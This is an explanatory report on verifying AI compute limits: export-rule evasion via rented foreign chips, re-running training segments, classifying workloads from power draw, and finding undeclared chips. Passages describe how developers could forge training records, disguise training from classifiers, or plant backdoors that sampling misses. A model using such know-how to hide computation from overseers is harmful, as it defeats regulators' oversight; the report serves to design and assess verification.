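Checkpoint files are small enough to carry. Training software commonly stores 12 to 16 bytes for each weight, so a checkpoint for a model with 100 billion weights takes up 1.2 to 1.6 terabytes. Training data can take up much more space. In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of it, according to *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a Wall Street Journal story in Mint. The checkpoint for a 100-billion-weight model would have fitted on one or two of those drives.

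The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers. If each held the usual eight chips, the cluster had about 2,400, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. The chips stayed in Malaysia, but Exame's *Para driblar sanções, China treina IA no exterior com chips dos EUA* (2025), a Brazilian summary of the same report, says the engineers went home with hundreds of gigabytes of model parameters.

A provider can prevent this only if it cuts off access to both the storage and the chips before the customer has copied the files. The 90-day notice period removes that chance by giving every existing customer time to download its checkpoints. Microsoft's Israeli customer apparently moved its data within days of a newspaper article.

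How long a cut-off delays the model depends on what other chips the developer can find. Suppose the developer planned to use 2,000 H100s for 90 days, or 180,000 chip-days, and the provider disconnects it on day 60, with 60,000 chip-days left. If it rents 757 H100s elsewhere and they work as efficiently, the remaining work takes about 79 days instead of 30, a delay of seven weeks. The new provider doesn't need a licence, because 757 H100s is just below the American threshold.

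Moving to a different kind of chip is harder. The weights are just numbers, but the training software may depend on Nvidia's hardware, and the developer would have to adapt and test it. Even to use rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the Chinese engineers spent more than eight weeks optimising their data and adjusting their training program before they flew there. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If it succeeds, other Chinese developers will have a better chance of moving unfinished runs to machines that American rules can't restrict.

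### A finished model

Once a model has been trained, a restriction on large clusters does little to stop its use. The developer can copy the weights to another country and run them on a few dozen chips. If the developer has published the weights, as DeepSeek did with V3, anyone may have downloaded them, and it is impossible to recall every copy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule removed this control and a companion provision extending it to some weights produced abroad. BIS has restricted the renting of chips in Malaysia but dropped its main control on transferring a model trained on those chips to the renter's home country.

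Compute restrictions can still limit how many people use a finished model. If one copy needs 32 H100s (an assumed figure), a customer renting 757 can run 23 copies, which might serve a company's staff but not hundreds of millions of users. ChinaTalk argues that the November threshold is low enough to cover large inference services as well as training. A provider could also disconnect a model it hosts, but the developer could restart it on other chips.

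The table shows how each restriction affects work at different stages.

| Restriction | Job already running | Next training run | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exports of new chips | Continues | Can use installed chips, but the cluster grows more slowly | Keeps running, with less room to add users |
| November 2026 rule, for an existing rental | Can continue until 17 February 2027; after that the operator needs a licence or risks its chip supply | Can also start before the deadline; later needs a licence if above the threshold | Customer keeps it; a large rented service needs a licence |
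| Immediate cut-off by a cloud provider | Stops, but can resume elsewhere from a downloaded checkpoint | Needs other chips | Stops on that provider's chips only |
| Refusal to renew an on-chip licence | Stops when the chips' allowance runs out | Can't run on those chips | Stops on those chips only |
| Export control on model weights | Continues | Continues | Transfer becomes illegal without a licence, but existing copies still work |

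## Checking a declared training run by repeating parts of it

New restrictions leave many chips running. To find out what those chips compute, governments have so far asked the developers. To confirm a developer's answer, a regulator has to connect the finished model to the computation that produced it. The most direct way is to repeat some of that computation.

### What a declaration is worth on its own

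The EU's AI Act contains the main reporting duty based on training compute. A developer whose general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers can know a run's size before it ends because they allocate chips well ahead of it, according to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The duty also covers open-source models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

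The developer calculates the total itself. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the developer may either track chip use or estimate the operations from the model's design, with an error of up to 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and still be within the permitted error.

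The usual estimate from a model's design is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two finished models would be the same size, and only the developer's records would show how many tokens were used to train each one.

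The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Act lets the Commission request information from developers and evaluate their models. Requests may expose contradictions in a developer's account, and an evaluation can show what a model is able to do. But a model's weights don't record how many operations were used to train it, so a developer with consistent false records could still understate the total.

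### Shavit's protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check such records. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.) The protocol relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a public formula calculates from a file of any size. Changing one digit of the file changes the code, and there is no known practical way to recover the file from the code or to build a different file with the same code.

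A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file today and show the file later, and the verifier can check that it is the same file. Handing over the hash is called a commitment because the developer can no longer substitute a different file without the verifier noticing.

The protocol works as follows:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware briefly freezes a chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It also records a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it.
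2. The developer keeps a training record, which contains the settings, the random seed, the data in the order of use, and regular checkpoints. It gives the verifier hashes of all of these.
3. The verifier picks chips at random from a register of owners. Inspectors check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For every hash, the developer has to identify the training record that leads to those weights.
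5. The verifier chooses segments of the record, each running from one checkpoint to the next. It loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
6. If the segments match, the verifier checks the record against the rule, for instance by adding up the FLOP.

The copying has to happen at random moments because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. Inspectors have to visit because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security. Most such attacks leave physical damage that inspectors can look for.

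Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run. The figures in the table are for chips as fast as an H100.

| Size of the forbidden run | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
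| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Too few chips to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. For a company with 100,000 chips, inspecting fewer than 1 per cent of them a year would probably reveal a run near the EU threshold. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. That is slightly fewer inspectors than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The comparison still holds because those chips would equal 30 million H100s, more than the 20 million that Epoch AI now estimates for the leading designers. Shavit's estimate assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which nobody has tried.

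These figures apply to runs of at least twice the stated size. A snapshot from the first half would look the same as one from a permitted run that stopped at the limit. To catch smaller violations, or catch a run before it finishes, the verifier would have to set a lower threshold and inspect more chips.

### Forged records and runs already under way

A developer could try to write a false training record that ends at the recorded weights. It might present a snapshot from training as the random starting weights, or report the stages of one long run as separate jobs. Shavit would block both tricks by requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known formula, so that the verifier can repeat the calculation.

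The developer could also be required to commit to its data and settings before training starts. It wouldn't yet know what the weights will be when the firmware copies them, so it couldn't design a false record to match. Committing in advance is harder with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

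Shavit doesn't claim that the protocol is secure against forgery. The protocol builds on proof of learning, a 2021 method for showing who trained a model, which other researchers soon found ways to fool. Forgery is also harder to detect in Shavit's setting, because a developer hiding a forbidden run knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on training. Baker and colleagues still list tests for forged code and data among the unsolved problems. The verifier does have one advantage, since it can keep some of its tests secret until the developer has committed to a record.

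A training run that began before the rules took effect is harder to check. The developer could commit to its latest checkpoint on the day the rules start, and the verifier could check everything after that. For earlier training, the verifier would have to rely on records that the developer had been free to edit. Older chips may also lack the security features that trustworthy logging needs. Re-execution could confirm how much compute a developer added to a model after the commitment date, but it couldn't establish the model's total compute as reliably.

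### How many segments to re-run

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the run did, so the verifier takes a random sample. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *k* of them, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose the record has 10,000 segments and 100 of them are false, so *f* is 1 per cent. If the verifier re-runs 300 segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This takes 3 per cent of the original computation. If the developer used 10,000 H100s for 90 days, the verifier needs 300 H100s for the same period.

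The chance of detection depends on how many segments the verifier re-runs, and hardly at all on the total number. If the developer divided the same run into 100,000 shorter segments, 300 re-runs would still give a 95 per cent chance and would take only 0.3 per cent of the original run's computation. But the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. Each checkpoint takes up 1.2 to 1.6 terabytes for a model with 100 billion weights, so even 10,000 take up 12,000 to 16,000 terabytes.

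Sampling is much worse at finding a small falsehood. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, 300 re-runs have a 3 per cent chance of including it. A single segment adds almost nothing to the total FLOP, so missing it hardly affects a check on a FLOP limit. It is a serious problem, though, if the verifier is looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a developer can insert a backdoor with only a few pieces of training data.

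### Why an honest re-run gives different numbers

The formula assumes that the verifier can always tell a false segment from a true one. But two honest runs of the same job often give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of rounding affects the answer.

Different AI chips can get slightly different results when adding the same numbers, because rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

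Software affects the order too. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, compared two versions of CUDA, Nvidia's basic software for its chips. A model's internal values differed by 1 to 5 per cent between the two versions. Separate chips of the same type gave identical results when the software and settings were the same.

In training, each step starts from the result of the last one, so small differences build up. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore checks short stretches, for which the developer has committed to the starting state and the data. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes another approach, rounding intermediate results to stop the differences from building up.

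The verifier also has to decide how much difference to accept. If the tolerance is so strict that one honest segment in 1,000 fails, an honest developer has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over 300 re-runs. If the tolerance is so loose that half of all false segments pass, and 1 per cent of segments are false, the chance of detection over the same 300 re-runs falls from 95 to 78 per cent. The verifier then needs about 600 re-runs to restore it. A clever cheat would reduce the chance of detection further by designing false segments to stay just within the tolerance.

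*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found such a gap when it tested checks on inference. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, honest errors were so large that an attacker could hide changes among them. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but using that format would slow down the work.

### Experiments on training

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test they called proof of training data. It relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on data it has just seen. The verifier measures how well the checkpoints before and after a segment each predict the data that the developer says it used in between. If the second checkpoint shows no special improvement on that data, the developer probably trained on something else. This takes less computation than repeating the training because the verifier only has to run the model.

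In experiments on small language models, the method caught every attack then known from research on proof of learning. But it gives only statistical evidence, and Donaghy and colleagues argue that such methods could miss the few pieces of data needed to plant a backdoor.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn make every operation exactly repeatable. They trained a model called Open-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, and fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the way the chips combined their results. Anyone can repeat a training step on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get the same result down to the last bit. Any difference is evidence of an error or a false record, so the verifier doesn't need to allow for small differences.

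On six servers with eight H100s each, the exact software ran about five times slower than a standard, well-optimised version. The run took 29.5 days and reached about 5 per cent of the chips' peak speed. To limit the slowdown, the team trained much of the model with 8-bit whole numbers, which made its predictions somewhat worse than those of a comparison model trained with 16-bit numbers.

Checking is slow as well. At the speed each chip reached, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a single step and well over two years to repeat them all. Donaghy and colleagues therefore suggest that many volunteers each check a few steps. Training Open-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula above, which is less than a two-thousandth of the EU threshold. So the experiment shows that exact checking is possible, but not that it is practical for a frontier model. Gensyn's overhead was about 400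 per cent, and Shavit thought that developers would accept 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent.

A verifier with the same type of chips and the same software as the developer could probably avoid most of this overhead, because it wouldn't need results that agree across different hardware. Cankaya cites a report in which DeepSeek claims that its software for the V4 model, which gives exactly repeatable results, adds little overhead. If that claim is right, a verifier would do better to buy matching chips than to ask for software that gives identical results on all hardware.

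### Experiments on inference

Checks on inference help enforce limits on training, because a developer could declare that its chips were answering users' questions when they were training a model. Inference is also easier to repeat than training, since the weights don't change.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a test that needs only the model's answers and the random seed. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, but a verifier using the same model, input and seed should nearly always choose the same token as the provider. In their experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. The verifier measures how far the remaining choices are from its own. It can also process a finished answer in one pass, often three to five times faster than the provider could generate it.

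The team tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights and collected about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. To simulate one form of cheating, they compressed the weights from 16 bits to four, which a provider might secretly do to save money. The test distinguished this from honest service almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A second version of the test, which compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, needed only two tokens.

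Differences in hardware weakened the test. When the honest set-ups for the largest model included both Nvidia's older A100 chips and its H200s, the basic test couldn't reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Cankaya's experiments suggest that verifiers often don't need a tolerance for inference. Cankaya ran two common, unmodified inference programs and got identical results whenever the chip type, software, weights, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together were the same. A few programs for compressed models were exceptions, because they add numbers in whatever order the numbers arrive.

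Cankaya also wrote software that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. For one part of a model with four billion weights, it matched all 71 million values from the real chips. The provider would have to record one extra number at each step, the number of requests it processed together. The experiments didn't cover training, where chips more often add numbers in the order they arrive, though developers can replace these sums.

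Sampling works well here because a large provider handles a huge number of requests. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 answers gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya calculates that this takes about one hundred-thousandth of the computation a large provider uses to handle a day's traffic. Three server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day, though reproducing the chips' rounding would probably require at least ten times as many.

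*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. The verifier can then compare hashes of the outputs. But a provider would have to use the whole-number version of the model for its customers, and would first have to check that it still performs well, because some of its operations only approximate the original's.

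### Checking without seeing the model

Gensyn could publish Open-1B's data and checkpoints because it had no secrets to protect. A frontier developer that did the same would give away its most valuable property, and a government might reveal military work.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides have inspected and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer gives the verifier hashes of its files. Later, the developer loads the files into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes. The cluster then re-runs the chosen segments of the training run and reports only a pass or a fail. It keeps no files afterwards.

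In the earlier example, the cluster would need 300 H100s, and developers that use other chips might need separate clusters. Getting both sides to trust the cluster is a harder problem, because the developer has to believe that nobody has hidden a transmitter in the building and the verifier has to believe that nobody has rigged the results. A regulator and a company in the same country could appoint a third party to run the cluster. For rival states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

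Secure hardware could make much of the repetition unnecessary. Some chips, including recent ones from Nvidia, can run a job in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change, and sign a statement of which code ran. *OVIG* (2026) considers this approach efficient but warns that researchers have found weaknesses even in protected AI jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-funded state, which is also a problem for on-chip licences.

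A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data that went into it, would need neither a shared building nor a trusted chip. Such proofs are currently too slow for checking a full training run. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prepare and more than 18 to prove. Training involves trillions of tokens and more computation on each. Shavit suggests using these proofs for small tasks, such as showing how far apart two checkpoints are.

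For large training runs, the trusted cluster is the most realistic of these options because it uses ordinary chips and repeats only a few per cent of the work. Its main obstacle is political and would be much easier to overcome within one country than between rival countries.

### What a pass proves

If 300 randomly chosen segments match, the verifier has strong evidence that the declared data and settings produced nearly all of the declared model. The verifier can then calculate the training FLOP from the record without relying on the developer's estimate.

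Passing this check doesn't prove that the developer ran nothing else. Shavit limits the guarantee to chips that the developer allows the verifier to monitor, and expects some chips to be exempt because AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. The remaining hours on monitored chips need other checks, such as classifying workloads from external signs, and so does undeclared compute.

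Exact re-execution can help a little with the remaining hours. Suppose a developer declares that a job ran for a month on slow software, but actually ran it on faster software and used the saved time for a secret model. The faster software would probably round numbers differently, so repeating the job on the declared software wouldn't exactly reproduce the original results. A check that tolerates small differences might miss the discrepancy.

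Passing the check also doesn't show that the model is safe. An auditor who repeats every step of Open-1B's training learns exactly which data went into it, but would still have to test how it behaves. The trusted cluster could run safety tests on the verified weights, so that both governments know they are testing the right model. The governments would first have to agree on which tests to use, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the science of evaluating models as in its early stages.

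## Telling training from other work without reading the data

In workload classification, a cloud provider or inspector uses outside signs, such as power draw and network traffic, to infer whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. This method needs none of the developer's code, data or checkpoints, and it can cover the chip time that re-running misses.

Cloud providers generally promise not to look at customers' code and data unless the customer agrees or the law compels them. Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collect readings on power, chip use and network traffic to keep their services running well. Rival governments have even more to protect, and in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest that states may come to guard their AI code as closely as the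 locations of their nuclear weapons.

### What training and inference look like from outside

Power draw over time is the most studied signal. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle together. They calculate how to change the weights, then exchange results, which takes about 30 per cent less power. The site's electricity demand therefore rises and falls about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

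Inference has no such pulse because requests arrive at random and the software keeps regrouping them. Separate copies of a model also work independently, so fluctuations in their power draw largely cancel out. If the power draw of 10,000 chips varies by 100 watts each in unison, the site's demand varies by a megawatt. If the chips vary independently, demand typically varies by only about 10 kilowatts, because the combined variation grows with the square root of the number of chips.

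Training also has a distinctive pattern of power use over longer periods. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs as steady industrial loads that stay near full power for days or months, while demand from inference varies randomly. Cloud companies have to plan for this difference. A study cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that inference servers left about 21 per cent of their power supply free for extra machines, while training servers left only about 3 per cent because they all peak at once.

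In training, traffic between chips follows the same cycle and becomes heavy each time groups of chips have to share their results across the whole cluster. In inference, the chips that run one copy of a model exchange data constantly, but separate copies exchange almost nothing.

Training involves less traffic in and out of the cluster than inference does. A training run can use data already in local storage, whereas an inference service receives questions and sends answers all day. The difference in volume is a weak clue, though, because text takes up little space.

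Chip utilisation, the share of time a chip is busy, tends to be steady in training and to follow users' demand in inference. Training also needs more memory for each weight. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes, but the chips training it must hold everything that goes into a checkpoint, which is at least 1.2 terabytes. Inference services need extra memory for users' conversations, though, so full memory doesn't prove that a chip is training.

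Training also takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference, because it involves both producing an output and working out how to change the weights, which takes twice as much calculation as producing the output. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, consider this difference the hardest to disguise. However, a verifier can use it directly only if it knows how many tokens the chips processed, which a power meter can't measure.

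### How well classifiers work

Early tests covered only cooperative users. Heim, Fist and colleagues cite a classifier that identified, with 95 per cent accuracy, which of ten model designs a job used. The classifier relied on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs, which nobody had tried to disguise. Heim and colleagues add that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use. The classifier's result is the closest evidence on whether an inspector could tell a recommender system from a language model, as the exemption in the November 2026 rule requires.

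Three studies from 2026 go further and include disguised training.

| Study | Where it measures | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters built into each chip, read once a second | 1,404 runs of 162 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU | Caught 98.9 per cent of training, with 3.1 per cent false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe clamped around one H200's power cables | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs | 97 per cent accuracy |
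| Kimpson and colleagues | A power meter for a whole data centre | Simulated five-minute power records, 200 of each kind | Caught at least 96 per cent of training, with 1 per cent false alarms |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier only detects whether a chip is training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguish between training, inference and non-AI work. They tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data. Training is recognizable by its weight updates, which inference does not have. During an update, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory and does less arithmetic, so its power draw briefly dips.

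Disguises made all three methods less reliable. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected an average of 92 per cent of the training when the kind of disguise was new to it. It detected between 43 and 87 per cent under the hardest disguises, which were designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Once it had been given examples of a disguise, it detected every case. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them. They missed training under the fourth much more often until they added a rule aimed at that disguise.

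Disguises also make training less efficient. The ones Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a day of observation still exposed 87 per cent of the runs. In a small experiment, training a model to the same standard under disguise took 93 per cent more compute. That model had only 30 million weights, so the increase for a frontier model could be quite different. The researchers also invented the disguises themselves, and a government with more money and time might find better ones.

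The most thoroughly tested signals are also the easiest for an operator to falsify. Rahman and Tajdari read counters through software on the machine. This works for a cloud provider checking a customer, because the provider controls the machine. An inspector who distrusts the operator can't rely on the operator's own software, and needs either tamper-resistant reporting built into the chip or a separate meter. Separate meters have been tested much less. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single chip, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated their data centre. The largest real machines in the three studies had eight chips.

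In the simulations, a site meter needed to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second blurred the pulse, and detection fell to about a third. The meter also has to be on the chips' side of any equipment that smooths the site's demand to protect the grid.

### Why most alarms could be false

High accuracy doesn't make an alarm reliable if forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 jobs, and 1 in 1,000 is forbidden training. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the permitted ones:

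forbidden jobs flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

permitted jobs flagged: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5 per cent

If the provider stopped every flagged job, it would stop 21 permitted jobs for each forbidden one. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when providers have to report their suspicions to a regulator.

The provider can improve these odds by using its billing records to exclude jobs that are too small to matter. If 1,000 large jobs remained and 50 of them were forbidden, the same classifier would raise about 48 real alarms and 19 false ones, so 71 per cent of the alarms would be real.

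Observing a site for longer also helps, but only if the verifier combines the readings sensibly. A verifier that judged each of a day's 288 five-minute periods separately, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag an honest operator about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from successive periods into one verdict, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation.

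More observation removes random errors but not errors caused by legitimate work that resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers evaluating a model on a large batch of questions, and servers that only process users' prompts, may pulse in much the same way. A chip's own power controls can also produce a regular signal. A site could have permission to fine-tune small models, which would produce a pulse too. In all these cases, observing for longer would only make the verifier more confident that there was a pulse.

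### Slow connections to the outside

A verifier could limit what the chips can do, so that it doesn't have to guess how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 H100s. The chips in a pod would keep their fast connections to each other but have only a very slow connection to everything outside. Such a pod could run a model that answers questions in text, but it would contribute little to a larger training run.

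Their calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, each pod works on different data and shares its proposed change to every weight after each step. At two bytes per weight, that comes to about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds:

810 gigabytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second, in each direction

Answering questions takes far less. The pod can read about 40,000 tokens a second, and each token fits in 17 bits:

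40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second

Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much outside traffic as text inference. The gap is smaller for distributed training, which lets distant groups of chips work on one model. Each group trains alone for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes. Scher and Thiergart assume that this can cut both the frequency and the size of the exchanges by a factor of 100.

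| Use of a pod of 128 H100s | Outside traffic, per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary large training run | 131 gigabytes each way |
| Distributed training with compressed exchanges | 13.1 megabytes each way |
| Text inference | 85 kilobytes, mostly incoming |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes each way |

At the suggested limit, an exchange that normally takes about ten minutes in distributed training would take 18 hours. Text inference would fit under the limit with some room to spare.

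The fixed sets of chips discussed earlier would have a similar limit built in at the factory. A pod limit uses network equipment, so it would also work for chips that are already installed. Inspectors could use visits and cameras to check the cables and switches without learning anything about the model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the system could be ready in under two years.

The limit would also hinder permitted work. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allows occasional fast transfers and that inspectors could monitor. A service that produces images or video might not fit under the limit. Like a fixed set, a pod could still train smaller models by itself, using up to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of peak speed, or roughly a sixth of the EU threshold.

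### Training that looks less like training

The limit depends on assumptions about distributed training. The hundredfold cut in frequency comes from experiments on models with at most 1.1 billion weights, and the cut in size comes from fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart concede that multiplying the two gives only a rough estimate. If the methods work worse on large models, the limit is stricter than it needs to be, but further advances could make it too loose. Distributed training also weakens the network signal a classifier uses, because heavy traffic no longer has to cross the whole cluster at every step. The power method has a similar weakness because Kimpson and colleagues designed it for chips that work in step.

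Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model's attempts at a task are inference, and only the learning that follows changes its weights. If 80 per cent of the chip time goes into the attempts (an assumed figure), the chips spend most of the training run doing the same work as a chatbot service. A classifier that labelled those hours as inference would identify the calculation correctly but miss that it was part of training.

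Scher and Thiergart see the same problem with models that learn from text written by other models. If generating that text took up most of the computing, their bandwidth limit would no longer slow training much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for governance.

The rule also has to define what counts as training, because a better classifier can't settle that. Suppose a run uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and 80 per cent of that goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. If the rule includes only the calculations that change the weights, only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP count, a fifth of the EU threshold.

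Classifiers also go out of date as new chips and software change the power and traffic patterns, so a verifier would have to keep collecting examples of permitted and forbidden work. Operators can adapt too, and they have more reason to do so once they can lose access to chips because of a classifier's result.

### What an alarm justifies

Heim and colleagues suggest using classifiers to check what customers declare. A customer with a large cluster would say what it planned to run, and the provider would investigate if the signals didn't match the declaration or the classifier was unsure. Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly letting inspectors read the code while they record the power draw. The inspectors would then leave and compare later readings with that record. Disguising training would be harder because the readings would have to match one known job, not just resemble inference.

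Baker and colleagues also propose using power meters to estimate how much computing a site did in total, which a verifier could compare with the declared jobs. They say researchers still have to find ways to predict how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw.

Suppose a company declares that its 10,000 H100s only serve a chatbot, but the site's power draw pulses once a second for a week. The company might be training a model or evaluating one on millions of questions. The pulse gives an inspector good reason to ask which, and to re-run part of whatever job the company then declares. It wouldn't justify shutting the site down, because both explanations fit the meter readings equally well.

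## Finding computing power that was never declared

A company could truthfully declare every job on its 10,000 known H100s and still break a limit on training by running the forbidden job on another 10,000 undeclared chips. Inspectors could confirm the declared jobs by re-running segments of them and reading power meters, but they can't do either at a building they don't know about.

Baker and colleagues treat missing hours at known data centres as a separate problem from missing chips, which could be in a hidden data centre or scattered in small groups.

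### Missing hours at a known site

At a known site, the verifier can start with the maximum number of chip-hours available, which is 7.2 million for 10,000 H100s over 30 days. It then subtracts the chip-hours used by jobs it has checked and those when it can confirm that chips were idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator passes if too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

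Suppose the checked jobs account for 70 per cent of the hours. The chips may have been idle for the other 2.16 million chip-hours. But if they ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could have performed:

2,160,000 × 3,600 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A developer that saved a checkpoint each month and resumed training from it the next would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three months. But a site that had declared all its computing could easily have a gap of this size. Epoch AI reports that AI data centres typically draw an average of only 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

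The verifier therefore needs evidence that the chips were idle, such as readings from its own power meter. Even then, an error of 5 per cent of the site's capacity could hide about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month.

### A worldwide chip balance

To find missing chips, the verifier has to work out how many exist and how many it can locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws up a worldwide balance of chips from Epoch AI's public estimates of sales up to the end of 2025.

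| Group | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Total produced | 20.2 | 100 per cent |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78 per cent |
| Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 | 6 per cent |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 | 17 per cent |

That leaves about 4.5 million without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten use an out-of-date figure when they write that Epoch AI had placed only 15 per cent of the total in identified facilities. The figure comes from Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which counted 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites when the world total was about 15 million.

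Epoch has since found much more. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, put coverage at 26 per cent in March 2026, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates 46 per cent for 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

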